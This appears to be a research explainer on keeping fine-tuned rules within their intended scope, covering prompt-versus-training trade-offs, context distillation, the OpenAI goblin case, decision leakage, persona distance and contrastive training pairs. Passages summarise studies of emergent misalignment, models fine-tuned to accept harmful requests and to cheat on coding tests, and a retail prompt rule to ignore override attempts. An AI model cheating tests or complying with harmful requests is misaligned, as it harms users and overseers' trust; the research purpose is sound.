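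Prompted behaviour also seems to drift back towards the way the model behaves without the prompt. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models a sarcastic or a cold persona for 100 turns. The cold persona became warmer in all three models, and the sarcastic one became less hostile, especially in two of them.

### A prompt against a trained default

If training has already given a model a bad habit, a prompt may suppress the habit without removing it. For example, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests, using training examples without a system prompt. It then tested the original and fine-tuned models with no system prompt, with one that told the model to refuse harmful requests, and with one that told it to accept them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model accepted.

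| System prompt | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
| Accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100% |

The instruction to refuse reduced acceptance by almost three quarters, but it did not restore the original behaviour. A company that finds spillover after training can use a prompt as a stopgap, as OpenAI did when a model kept mentioning goblins, but it should still correct the weights.

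The original model's developer had also trained it to refuse, and it still refused about 24% of requests when the system prompt told it to accept them. Training therefore gives a rule some protection against a contrary instruction, though far from complete in this case. One model with four billion weights can't show how large either effect would be in a frontier model. The fine-tuning was also extreme, since it taught the model to accept every request and included no examples of a prompt that called for refusal.

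### Context distillation

A rule can start as a prompt and later move into the weights through context distillation, a method Stephan and colleagues credit to Askell and colleagues (2021). A teacher model, usually a frozen copy of the original model, receives the rule before each training request. A student model, which starts from the same weights, receives only the request and learns to answer as the teacher does. In the method's original form, the teacher generates the answers and the student trains on them with supervised fine-tuning.

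This leaves a gap between training and use. The student practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but once deployed it has to continue its own, including any that start badly. On-policy versions from 2025 and 2026 let the student write the training answers. For each token of such an answer, the teacher reads the rule, the request and the answer so far, and supplies its own probabilities for the next token. Training then minimizes

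L = (1/T) · Σₜ KL( πₜ ‖ τₜ )

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, πₜ the student's probabilities for token t, and τₜ the teacher's. With the student first, the loss mainly penalizes tokens that the teacher, having read the rule, considers unlikely.

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, a Llama model with three billion weights answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly on its own and 66.4% with a system prompt written for the task. Without the prompt, it answered 71.0% correctly after an older kind of distillation and 76.3% after on-policy distillation. The distilled models, or students, probably beat the prompted model because they had also practised on questions of the same type. In a similar medical test on another small model, accuracy was higher when the teacher stayed frozen (56.8%) than when it changed along with the student (50.0%).

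Both versions of the loss train the student to match the teacher's behaviour with the rule in its prompt, including its mistakes. Neither contains any information about where the rule should apply. Suppose the emoji rule in the prompt causes the teacher to leave the smiling face out of 40% of emails to the sister. If the training requests include such emails, the loss is lowest when the student also leaves it out of 40% of them. The teacher's errors of judgement on individual requests then become part of the student's default behaviour, and deleting the prompt no longer removes them.

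Leaving the sister's emails out of the training data avoids copying the error directly, but the student may still extend the rule to them. A better approach is to choose the teacher's input according to the request:

- for in-scope requests, the teacher sees the rule, so the target is π₀(y|c, x);
- for out-of-scope requests, it doesn't, so the target is π₀(y|x).

Someone then has to decide in advance which requests are in scope, information that plain distillation lacks. Stephan and colleagues' version "with negatives" took a similar approach.

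On-policy training passes on only some of a teacher's errors. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested when a student picks up an error from its teacher. Qwen3 students that already made the error in at least 0.11% of their answers reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps. A student that never made the error did not learn it, because the student learns from its own answers and an error it never produces has almost no effect on the loss. The threshold varied between models, and learning a common behaviour could also lead a student to learn a related rare one.

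This offers little protection when a rule removes a habit. A model that ends 90% of its emails to the sister with an emoji already leaves it out of the other 10%, which is far above the threshold. A rule that adds something unusual, such as speaking like a pirate when the subject is cars, may be less likely to spread this way, but it could also be hard to teach with on-policy training.

The text given to the teacher also matters. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) compared giving the teacher a few sentences on formatting with giving it the correct solution to each problem. The short instructions improved results on the training task and avoided most of the loss on other datasets. This is encouraging for simple rules, but the study measured accuracy, not spillover.

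Restoring the original prompt after distilling a rule can also make a model less accurate. Wang and colleagues did this after on-policy distillation and found that accuracy fell in 8 of 14 setups, sometimes on questions that the student had answered correctly without the prompt. Distillation had shaped the student's answers only when the prompt was absent. Penalising differences between the student's answers with and without the prompt lowered the rate at which the prompt turned correct answers into wrong ones, by an average of 7.2 percentage points. An operator who distils a rule should either delete the old prompt or test the two together.

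### Three rules and where to put them

Take a retailer with one assistant that answers customers and also drafts documents for staff. It handles 50,000 requests a day.

A temporary product notice belongs in the prompt. Suppose a retailer wants its assistant to tell customers who ask about ordering a certain kettle that deliveries are running two weeks late, but only until the end of January. Preparing and testing a trained version could take up much of the month, and the retailer would then have to undo it. A one-sentence notice in the prompt adds little to each request. The main risk is that the assistant will mention the delay to people who already own the kettle and want to descale it, so the notice should say to mention it only when the customer asks about ordering or delivery. The retailer's software can also add the notice only to conversations that mention the kettle. This keeps it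 out of most requests, and the wording can handle the rest. Someone should set a date for deleting the notice, since the model may not know when January has ended.

**A house style for incident reports.** The style guide is 2,000 tokens long and should affect incident reports but not, for example, an apology to a customer about the same incident. The choice depends on how staff ask for a report. If they use a dedicated form, a prompt is again the better choice. The software can add the guide to the prompt only when staff use that form, so the guide can't affect the apology.

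If staff ask in ordinary conversation, the guide has to accompany every request, or something has to guess which requests need it. If 2% of requests were for incident reports, the model would read 98 million tokens a day for requests that don't need the guide, and it could wrongly apply the style to any of them. Training makes sense at that volume, provided the style is stable and the data include apologies and other near-scope requests. Running the guide as a prompt for a few weeks first is still worthwhile, because staff corrections will show which documents the rule should cover, and the corrected reports can become training examples.

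**Some safety rules must stay in force even if users try to switch them off.** For example, the assistant must never give one customer's address to another person. The retailer should both train the model on this rule and state it in the prompt, without relying fully on either. Training keeps the rule in force if someone edits the prompt carelessly, and gives it some resistance to contrary instructions. The training data should include customers asking for their own address and receiving it, or the model may start refusing them too. The prompt should also tell the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, and the retailer should test the trained model with that prompt in place.

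Even GPT 5.4 still failed to hold the rule in 1.7% of conflicts in McCauley and colleagues' test. At that rate, if attempts were independent, a user who made 40 of them would have about an even chance of getting past the rule at least once. A firm guarantee has to come from outside the model. The software should give the model only the logged-in customer's records, so that it has no other customer's address to reveal.

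## How far ordinary fine-tuning spreads a rule, and why

A rule trained into the weights can spread even when training rewards it under only one system prompt. The best-documented case in a widely used product is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained why several generations of the company's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

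### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who used humour to undercut pretension. OpenAI trained this style with reinforcement learning, using a reward that applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The reward unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins. OpenAI later compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers containing those words.

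The habit first became visible after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the rise did not seem alarming. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". These shares imply that the average Nerdy response mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

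When the company tracked mentions over the course of training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. The two rates stayed far apart, because a fivefold rise from a very low rate still gives a low rate. But a reward that applied only under the Nerdy prompt had changed the answers the model gave without it.

The habit then grew stronger through supervised fine-tuning, which often uses a model's own outputs as examples. Some of the rewarded outputs mentioned goblins, so training on them made the model more likely to mention goblins again. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI does not say how much of the spread came from the reward itself and how much came from training on the model's outputs.

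OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the developer prompt (a system prompt that the developer writes) for Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

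### How many decisions a narrow update changes

Most spillover is harder to find than the word "goblin", which anyone can search for. Usama and Qadir measured it by comparing models' decisions, before and after narrow updates, on a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions. The questions came from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science, news and film reviews. A model's decision was the option letter it gave the highest probability.

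For each update, the researchers declared a scope before training, then counted the out-of-scope questions on which the trained model chose a different letter from the original model. This measure of leakage needs no answer key because it only compares the two models' choices.

They trained four updates with LoRA:

- The medical update used 2,000 medical exam questions, and its scope was medical questions.
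- The legal update used 2,000 questions about court decisions, and its scope was legal questions.
- The relabelling update taught a company rule, to file science and technology news under "Business", from 2,000 news articles. Its scope was questions about the topic of a news story.
- The fact-editing update taught 400 false facts, and its scope was reworded statements of those facts.

The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results on questions set aside for testing. The leakage column covers two training runs, and the other columns cover only the first.

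| Model and update | Share of questions in scope | In-scope decisions changed | Leakage | Share of all changes that were in scope | Change in out-of-scope accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9%, 8.4% | 33.5% | +1.1 |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5%, 9.3% | 24.0% | +0.2 |
| Qwen, relabelling | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8%, 16.3% | 9.7% | −10.5 |
| Qwen, fact editing | 2.2% | 87.6% | 98.1%, 97.2% | 1.9% | −68.2 |
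| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9%, 14.2% | 25.2% | +0.8 |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6%, 14.5% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
| Llama, relabelling | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5%, 32.6% | 7.6% | −11.0 |
| Llama, fact editing | 2.2% | 91.9% | 81.3%, 86.7% | 2.4% | −52.0 |

Excluding fact editing, the updates changed 8% to 33% of out-of-scope decisions. Numerical noise explains little of this, since rerunning an unchanged model with different batches changed fewer than 1% of its decisions.

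The medical update on Qwen shows how so many changes can fall outside the scope. Medical questions were 18.4% of the total, and the model changed its answers to 22.1% of them, or 4.1% of all questions. It also changed 9.9% of its answers to the other 81.6%, or 8.1% of all questions, so only about a third of the changes were medical. Across the medical, legal and relabelling updates, the in-scope share of changes ranged from about 7% to 36%. Because this share depends heavily on the mix of questions, the leakage rate is a better basis for comparing updates. If half the questions had been medical, with the same rates of change, 69% of the changes would have been in scope.

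Average accuracy would have shown the damage from the relabelling update but not the changes from the medical and legal ones. Llama's out-of-scope accuracy rose by 0.8 points after the medical update, but 12.6% of its out-of-scope answers switched between right and wrong. Usama and Qadir found the same pattern in ten public fine-tunes of the same two models, which changed 6% to 14% of decisions while moving accuracy by at most 1.7 points. One of them, an adaptation to Russian, changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

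Larger models leaked somewhat less, but not consistently. Medical leakage in the Qwen family fell from 8.4–9.9% at 7 billion weights to 6.9–7.5% at 72 billion. Leakage from the relabelling update, however, rose from 6.9–9.9% at 32 billion weights to 13.8–15.1% at 72 billion.

The letter a model picks on a multiple-choice question is a coarse measure of its behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model's emails have become stiffer, and it can change when the model's confidence in an answer falls only from 51% to 49%.

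### Close decisions change first

The simplest explanation for leakage is that training disturbs the whole model slightly, and that a slight disturbance is enough to change decisions that were already close. Suppose the original model gives option A a probability of 52% and option B 48%. The gap between their log-probabilities, called the margin, is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 nats. If training lowers A's log-probability by just over 0.04 and raises B's by the same amount, the decision changes. More generally, if training moves the log-probability of every option by at most δ, then

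the decision can change only where margin ≤ 2δ

At a margin of 8 nats, the model assigns its chosen option about 3,000 times the probability of the next most likely one, so a small disturbance will not change the choice.

The medical and legal updates fit this account well. They changed 50% to 60% of out-of-scope decisions that were nearly tied, but only 0.1% to 0.4% of those with margins above 8 nats. Margin predicted which decisions would change much better than similarity to the update's scope or training data did, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 compared with 0.42 to 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the leakage from medical training also had little to do with medicine, since 74% to 85% of the out-of-scope changes appeared in at least two other models with different updates.

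Near-ties explain only part of the leakage, however. Usama and Qadir also counted leakage after excluding the small share of questions on which noise alone could change the answer. The medical update on Qwen still changed 8.6% of the remaining out-of-scope decisions, compared with 9.9% before the exclusion.

Margin was a much poorer predictor for the relabelling update, with a score of 0.64. The training data for this update had an unintended pattern in which the news questions always listed their options in the same order, with "Business" as option C and "Science/Technology" as option D. A model could fit the examples by learning to prefer C to D, without learning anything about news. Of the out-of-scope decisions that changed, 82% to 84% moved to C and none moved to D. Shuffling the options in each training example reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama.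 The intended change remained, and the loss of accuracy disappeared.

Something similar probably explains why the fact edits leaked so much. All 400 training examples taught something false, so a model could fit them by choosing false answers in general. Adding 400 true facts cut leakage from 98.1% to 12.1% on Qwen and from 81.3% to 32.1% on Llama, but it also roughly halved the success of the edits.

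### The model's default character

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes a different explanation, in which the spread depends on the prompt used during training. It uses "persona" for the character a model takes on under a given system prompt. Without instructions, most chat models behave as a helpful assistant, which the paper calls the default persona. If this default also influences the model under every other prompt, as the paper proposes, then training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona would alter the default and affect behaviour everywhere, whereas training under one that evokes a very different persona would mostly alter that persona alone.

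To test the idea, the researchers taught four behaviours to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising users' solutions, and cheating on coding tests. They trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. For each model they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

leaving out any prompt that explicitly asked for the behaviour. (For reasoning, the score measured length instead of a rate.) A narrowness of 60 points means that the behaviour mostly stayed with its prompt, and a narrowness of zero means that it was equally common everywhere.

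The researchers measured how far each persona was from the default before this training. They had the original model read 10,000 web texts under each system prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last input token, and compared the direction of that average with the one for the default prompt. Behaviours trained under prompts further from the default spread less. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Distance is therefore useful for ranking prompts, but it doesn't predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

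"You are a helpful assistant" is close to the default, and behaviours trained under it spread widely. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. Cheating was about equally common under that prompt (69.0%) and others (69.5%). Goblin training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, gave a narrowness of 61.9 points. OpenAI's figures also show goblins concentrated under one prompt, but even a low rate under other prompts becomes noticeable when those prompts account for 97.5% of responses.

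A correlation can't establish that the distance matters, so the researchers also changed the distance. They first trained a model under the Playful Mentor prompt to answer web texts as it would under a different prompt. Then they taught it the new behaviour under Playful Mentor as before. As a control, they gave one model unrelated first-stage training, which made it behave under an "Echo" prompt as it would under an "Amnesiac" one.

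| First-stage training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: praise | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful made like default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful made like Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful made like Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful made like Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
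| Unrelated prompts | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the prompt close to the default made all three behaviours spread further. This is the strongest evidence for the account, though two results weaken it. The unrelated training reduced the narrowness of praise from 26.0 to 16.9 while hardly changing the distance, so extra training of any kind may contribute to the spread. Among the other targets, a smaller distance did not reliably mean wider spread.

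Ordinary earlier training can have the same effect. A first round of training a model to mention goblins, without a system prompt, reduced the narrowness of praise it later learned under other prompts from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Training the same behaviour in both rounds reduced narrowness even more, from 63.5 to 4.8 for goblins, but this is less surprising because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins without a prompt. A company that fine-tunes a model several times may therefore find its later rules harder to contain.

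Earlier training can also determine which other behaviours a model picks up when it is taught a new one. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues trained two open models, with nine and 20 billion weights, on documents about invented characters who each had two unrelated traits. "Ducky", for example, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends. The documents alone did not make the models discourage friendships, but the models began to do so after further training only to explain science like a rubber duck. Across three characters and both models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions that invited it, and never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents.

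The link was fairly specific. Training the nine-billion-weight model on a similar trait that the documents did not mention, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics, brought out the second trait in at most 10% of answers. Links could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents in which another character discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document connected ducks with whisky. Testing the model before the final round of training would not have revealed a problem. The tests used only ten questions per trait, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the effect is large.

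*The Persona Hierarchy Model* varied only the system prompt, whereas the emoji rule depends on who will receive an email. The paper leaves open whether the same relationship holds when the context comes from the request or from earlier in the conversation.

### A broad change is easier to learn

If every training example is an email to the boss, "never use emojis" fits the data as well as "never use emojis in emails to my boss", so learning the condition does not lower the loss.

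Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the broad solution is also easier to reach. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it give harmful answers in others. In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then sometimes suggested self-harm or made racist remarks in reply to unrelated questions.

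Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared models that were misaligned in general with models misaligned only in the trained area. According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A KL penalty could suppress general misalignment, but the misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

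Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than the other. Any advantage they found was small, and it shrank as they sampled more answers. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the worse it behaved elsewhere, which matches the relationship in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. This evidence is modest because the search used one dataset and varied one kind of training setting.

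Changing the training data worked better. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers in four areas (code, law, medicine and security) and tried several safeguards. One was a KL penalty on the training prompts. Another added harmless examples on other subjects, equal to 5% of the data. A third selected those examples by favoring answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table averages the results over the four areas.

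| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the training prompts | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary examples | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty almost stopped the spread but also cut the trained behaviour nearly in half, because it penalized change even on the prompts where the model was supposed to learn that behaviour. In a separate test, it prevented the model from learning arithmetic with swapped symbols. The added examples stopped most of the spread and left the trained behaviour intact. Ordinary training can therefore reach a fairly narrow solution when the data include examples that contradict the broad one.

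It is unclear how narrow that solution was. The general test had only eight questions, each in three formats, and they were far from the trained areas, so it would not show whether a model that had learned to give bad medical advice also gave bad advice about diet or exercise. Each result also came from a single run.

One reason why broad changes are easy may lie in how fine-tuning acts inside the model. If μ is the average of a layer's input x over many prompts for the trained task, the term BAx that a LoRA adapter adds splits into two parts:

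BAx = BAμ + BA(x − μ)

An adapter's effect can be split into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, separated the two in 18 models trained on 17 tasks and nine behaviours. The constant part alone retained about 85% of the adapters' gains. A simpler adapter, which learned one fixed vector per layer, matched LoRA's average accuracy on the tasks (74.6% against 74.5%).

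A fixed push contains no condition such as "only if the email is to the boss". It can still affect prompts differently, but only because of how the original model processes it. If the training data never require such a difference, little keeps the push from affecting other prompts. This link to spillover is an inference, because Gröger and colleagues did not measure out-of-scope behaviour. Adapters also kept 61% of their task gains after the researchers removed the constant part, so the models did not depend on it entirely.

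A model's earlier learning may affect how easily training can separate two behaviours. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studied tiny two-layer networks that had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Some networks saw both tasks equally often from the start, while others saw mostly one task at first. The networks that saw both equally used the same attention layer for both tasks, and disabling it reduced accuracy to 42.9% on one task and 51.9% on the other. In the networks that saw mostly one task at first, disabling that layer ruined performance on one task but left accuracy on the other at 99.1%.

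The researchers then trained the networks to refuse one task, with the other task making up 10% of the examples. Networks with a shared pathway wrongly refused the second task much more often than networks with separate pathways, which rarely did so. The difference was largest early in this training. Copying symbols is much simpler than writing emails, but the experiment shows how the same fine-tuning can spread a rule to other tasks in one model and not in another. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model has no control over whether earlier training gave its tasks shared or separate pathways.

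Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment generalizes so broadly, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which also notes that measured rates change when a different judge scores the same answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but most of that effect came from differences in the length of the training answers and largely disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. Some of what looks like a value or character spreading may be a superficial pattern spreading, much like the preference for option C.

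### How the explanations fit together

These accounts are compatible. In each, training changes something that many prompts share, and data from inside the scope do not limit that change. The shared part may be a default character, a fixed push or a common pathway, which could be the same thing described at different levels. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified one possible link between them, a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations that became stronger when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. Bad advice on one subject may therefore spread by making a generally bad character more active.

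Each account also leaves gaps. Small margins explain which answers a medical update is likely to change, but not why the relabelling update pushed answers towards C. The default persona helps explain why a behaviour crosses from one system prompt to another, but does little to explain why two updates trained in the same chat format leak by very different amounts. The ease of broad solutions explains why a rule spreads at all, but not how far. A model fine-tuned only on emoji-free emails to the boss could learn to avoid emojis in all emails, to avoid them everywhere, or to be more formal in general, and all three would fit the examples.

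Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and only Usama and Qadir tested one as large as 72 billion. OpenAI's case involves frontier models, but the company published no controlled comparison that would separate the possible causes. For example, nobody has shown that the persona correlations hold in frontier models.

A trial run may be more useful for predicting spillover than any of these theories. Usama and Qadir ran short pilot versions of their updates, with a quarter of the training steps, and forecast the effects of the full versions from the decisions that changed in the pilots. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the forecasts scored 0.85 to 0.96 in seven of eight cases. The forecasts did not reduce the leakage. A developer would have had to declare 19% to 40% of all traffic in scope to bring it down to 5% by that means alone.

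## Writing training examples that mark where the rule stops

The most direct way to reduce spillover is to add training examples that a broader version of the rule gets wrong. For "never use emojis", one such example is an email to a teammate that keeps its smiling-face emoji. Contrastive data include responses that follow the rule on prompts within its scope and responses that don't apply it on similar prompts outside its scope. C3PO generates such data automatically but leaves out borderline cases, so a developer has to write those examples by hand.

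### From a rule to pairs of examples

For the emoji rule, the work could go as follows:

1. Write the scope as a test that two people would apply alike. "Emails to my boss" is too vague, since it leaves open what happens when the boss is only copied. A better version is: "The user wants the text of an email to send, and someone the user reports to is in the 'To' line." Two people then label the same 50 requests separately, and wherever they disagree, the test needs another clause.
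2. List the features that decide the matter. This test has three: whether the text is an email, whether the user wants to send it, and whether the recipient is someone the user reports to.
3. For each feature, write pairs of requests that differ only in that feature, with one request in scope and the other out of scope.
4. Vary everything else from pair to pair, including subject, length, language, names and system prompt.
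5. Add the answers. In-scope requests get answers without emojis, and the others get the original model's own answers.
6. Keep whole categories for testing, such as all thank-you notes or everything in Spanish. Holding back random examples is not enough, because a model can do well on them by recognising a familiar kind of request.

Five pairs might look like this:

| What differs | In scope | Out of scope |
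|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "Email my boss, Dana, to say the team lunch is on Thursday." | "Email my teammate, Dana, to say the team lunch is on Thursday." |
| Email or chat | "Write an email telling my boss we won the contract." | "Write a chat message telling my boss we won the contract." |
| Task | "Here is my boss's email about the summer party. Write my reply." | "Here is my boss's email about the summer party. Turn it into a poster." |
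| Relationship, without the word "boss" | "Priya runs my department. Email her congratulations on her marathon." | "Priya runs the department next door. Email her congratulations on her marathon." |
| Recipient, named much earlier | The user asks for an email to their boss and, six messages later, for a shorter version. | The user asks for an email to a teammate and, six messages later, for a shorter version. |

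The second and third pairs mention the boss on both sides, and the fourth mentions the boss on neither, so a model that reacts to the word "boss" will get some of them wrong. A sixth pair could move the boss from the "To" line to the copy line. An email that only copies the boss is out of scope under this test. Someone else might put it in scope, but the examples should then reflect that decision.

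The first four pairs have cheerful subjects because a near-scope example contradicts "never use emojis" only if its answer contains one. The original model probably never uses emojis in resignation letters, so it makes sense to choose prompts on which it often does. Choosing among its answers is riskier. If it uses an emoji in 30% of emails to teammates and the training data include only those emails, training will push the rate towards 100%, which is also spillover. It is safer to select the prompts and keep all the model's answers, with or without emojis.

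For in-scope requests, the best answer is usually the original one with as few changes as possible. Here a program can delete the emojis. If a person or another model rewrites the email, the new version may also be shorter or more formal, and the fine-tuned model will learn that too.

There is no established number of pairs to write. Stephan and colleagues generated 960 near-scope prompts per rule, which is a reasonable rough upper limit for a simple rule. Adding more does not always help, since they found that giving near-scope examples too much weight made the model follow the rule less often where it should apply.

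### Why similar examples teach more than random ones

A small calculation shows what a pair contributes. Suppose a model decides whether to apply a rule by adding up weighted features of the request. It applies the rule to request x with probability σ(w · f(x)), where f(x) lists the features and w their weights. If all weights start at zero, one training step on an in-scope request a and an out-of-scope request b changes them by

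Δw = (η/2) · ( f(a) − f(b) )

where η is the step size. Any feature that a and b share cancels out.

A simple model might score requests by adding up weights for three features: the request is about work, it asks for an email, and the recipient is the boss. The in-scope example, a work email to the boss, has the values (1, 1, 1). If the out-of-scope example is a caption for a dog photo, (0, 0, 0), training raises all three weights equally. A work email to a teammate, (1, 1, 0), then scores two thirds as high as the email to the boss, so the rule spreads beyond its scope. If the out-of-scope example is the teammate's email instead, training raises only the weight for the boss. Language models are far more complicated, but they too can reduce their loss by using any feature that separates the two kinds of example.

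Researchers used such pairs to train text classifiers before anyone used them for rules of conduct. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) used a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how the second relates to the first. Many models could guess the answer without reading the premise. One small network that was given only the hypothesis reached 69% accuracy. The remedy was to revise one sentence of an example so that the correct answer changed. When the same hypothesis appears with two premises and two different answers, the hypothesis alone no longer determines the answer. After the hypothesis-only network was retrained on the original and revised examples together, its accuracy fell to 44%.

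The paper also compared training sets for a model that read both sentences:

| Training examples | Accuracy on original test items | Accuracy on revised test items |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300, original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

On the revised items, a model trained on 8,300 examples that included revisions scored slightly higher than one trained on 500,000 that didn't. The advantage came entirely from items with a revised premise (64.6% against 54.3%), and the model trained on the larger set still scored higher on items with a revised hypothesis. The revised test items also came from the same editing process as the revised training items, which favours the model trained on revisions. That model did worse on original items than one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Pairs should therefore supplement ordinary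 in-scope and unrelated examples.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applied the same idea to testing. It defines the local decision boundary around an input x as all inputs within some small distance of x, together with their correct labels. A contrast set C(x) is any sample of these, and a model is consistent on it only if

ŷ = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

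where ŷ is the model's answer and y′ the correct one. A model that never uses emojis gets the in-scope half of every pair right, but it fails every pair in which the other email should have one. The *PairPref* test of stored preferences scored models in a similar way.

Pairs can also leave out part of the boundary. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when several features matter but the revisions change only a few of them, which is common when the people writing the revisions rely on simple patterns. In the formula for Δw, a feature that never differs within a pair cancels, even if it matters. If every pair for the emoji rule changed only the recipient, the model would learn nothing from them about the difference between an email and a chat message, so step 3 calls for pairs on each feature.

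### Data that fit the wrong rule

Well-chosen prompts don't help if the answers follow some simpler pattern. Two updates from Usama and Qadir's experiments show how easily this happens.

The relabelling update was meant to teach the models to label science and technology news "Business", but it also taught them to prefer option C to option D, because the options always came in the same order. D was never the right answer in the 2,000 training examples, so a model could lower its loss by avoiding D whatever the question was about. Shuffling the options removed most of the leakage, but the rest was still more than ten times the self-disagreement floor, which is how often the unchanged model disagrees with itself because of numerical noise.

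Adding examples from elsewhere also helped. When Usama and Qadir left the options unshuffled but added 1,000 other questions paired with the original model's choices, Qwen's leakage fell from 21.8% to 6.6%. Some of those choices were presumably D, which contradicted the shortcut. The same addition helped the medical update less, reducing leakage from 9.9% to 6.5%. Random examples seem to work well against a crude error like the preference for C, but less well against the diffuse changes that remain.

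The fact-editing update taught only answers that the original model treated as wrong, so every example fit the pattern "choose something other than your usual answer". Qwen learned this pattern so thoroughly that its accuracy on out-of-scope questions fell to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing. To score that far below chance, a model has to identify the right answer and avoid it.

Adding 400 true facts reduced Qwen's overall leakage to 12.1%. It also reduced leakage on near-scope questions, which asked about other subjects but had the same form and options as the edited facts. Qwen changed 91.7% of its answers to these questions without the true facts and 30.3% with them. A KL penalty on general out-of-scope questions, used without the true facts, reduced overall leakage further, to 5.3%, but Qwen still changed 89.4% of its near-scope answers. Near-scope questions made up only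 3.6% of the traffic, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

The true facts also weakened the edit. The share of reworded questions that Qwen answered with the new false fact rose by 71.4 points without them and by 29.3 points with them. One likely reason is that nothing in the wording separates a fact the model should change from one it should keep, so the model has to memorise which is which. Contrastive data should weaken the edit less when the scope depends on something visible in the request, such as the recipient of an email.

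Before training, developers can list the simplest patterns that fit every example, such as the correct option always being the same letter, or every new answer being shorter than the original or disagreeing with it. Some examples should break each pattern. A simple classifier can help find patterns in the prompts. If it can still tell in-scope prompts from out-of-scope ones after someone removes the words that indicate scope, the two groups differ in some other way that the model can also use.

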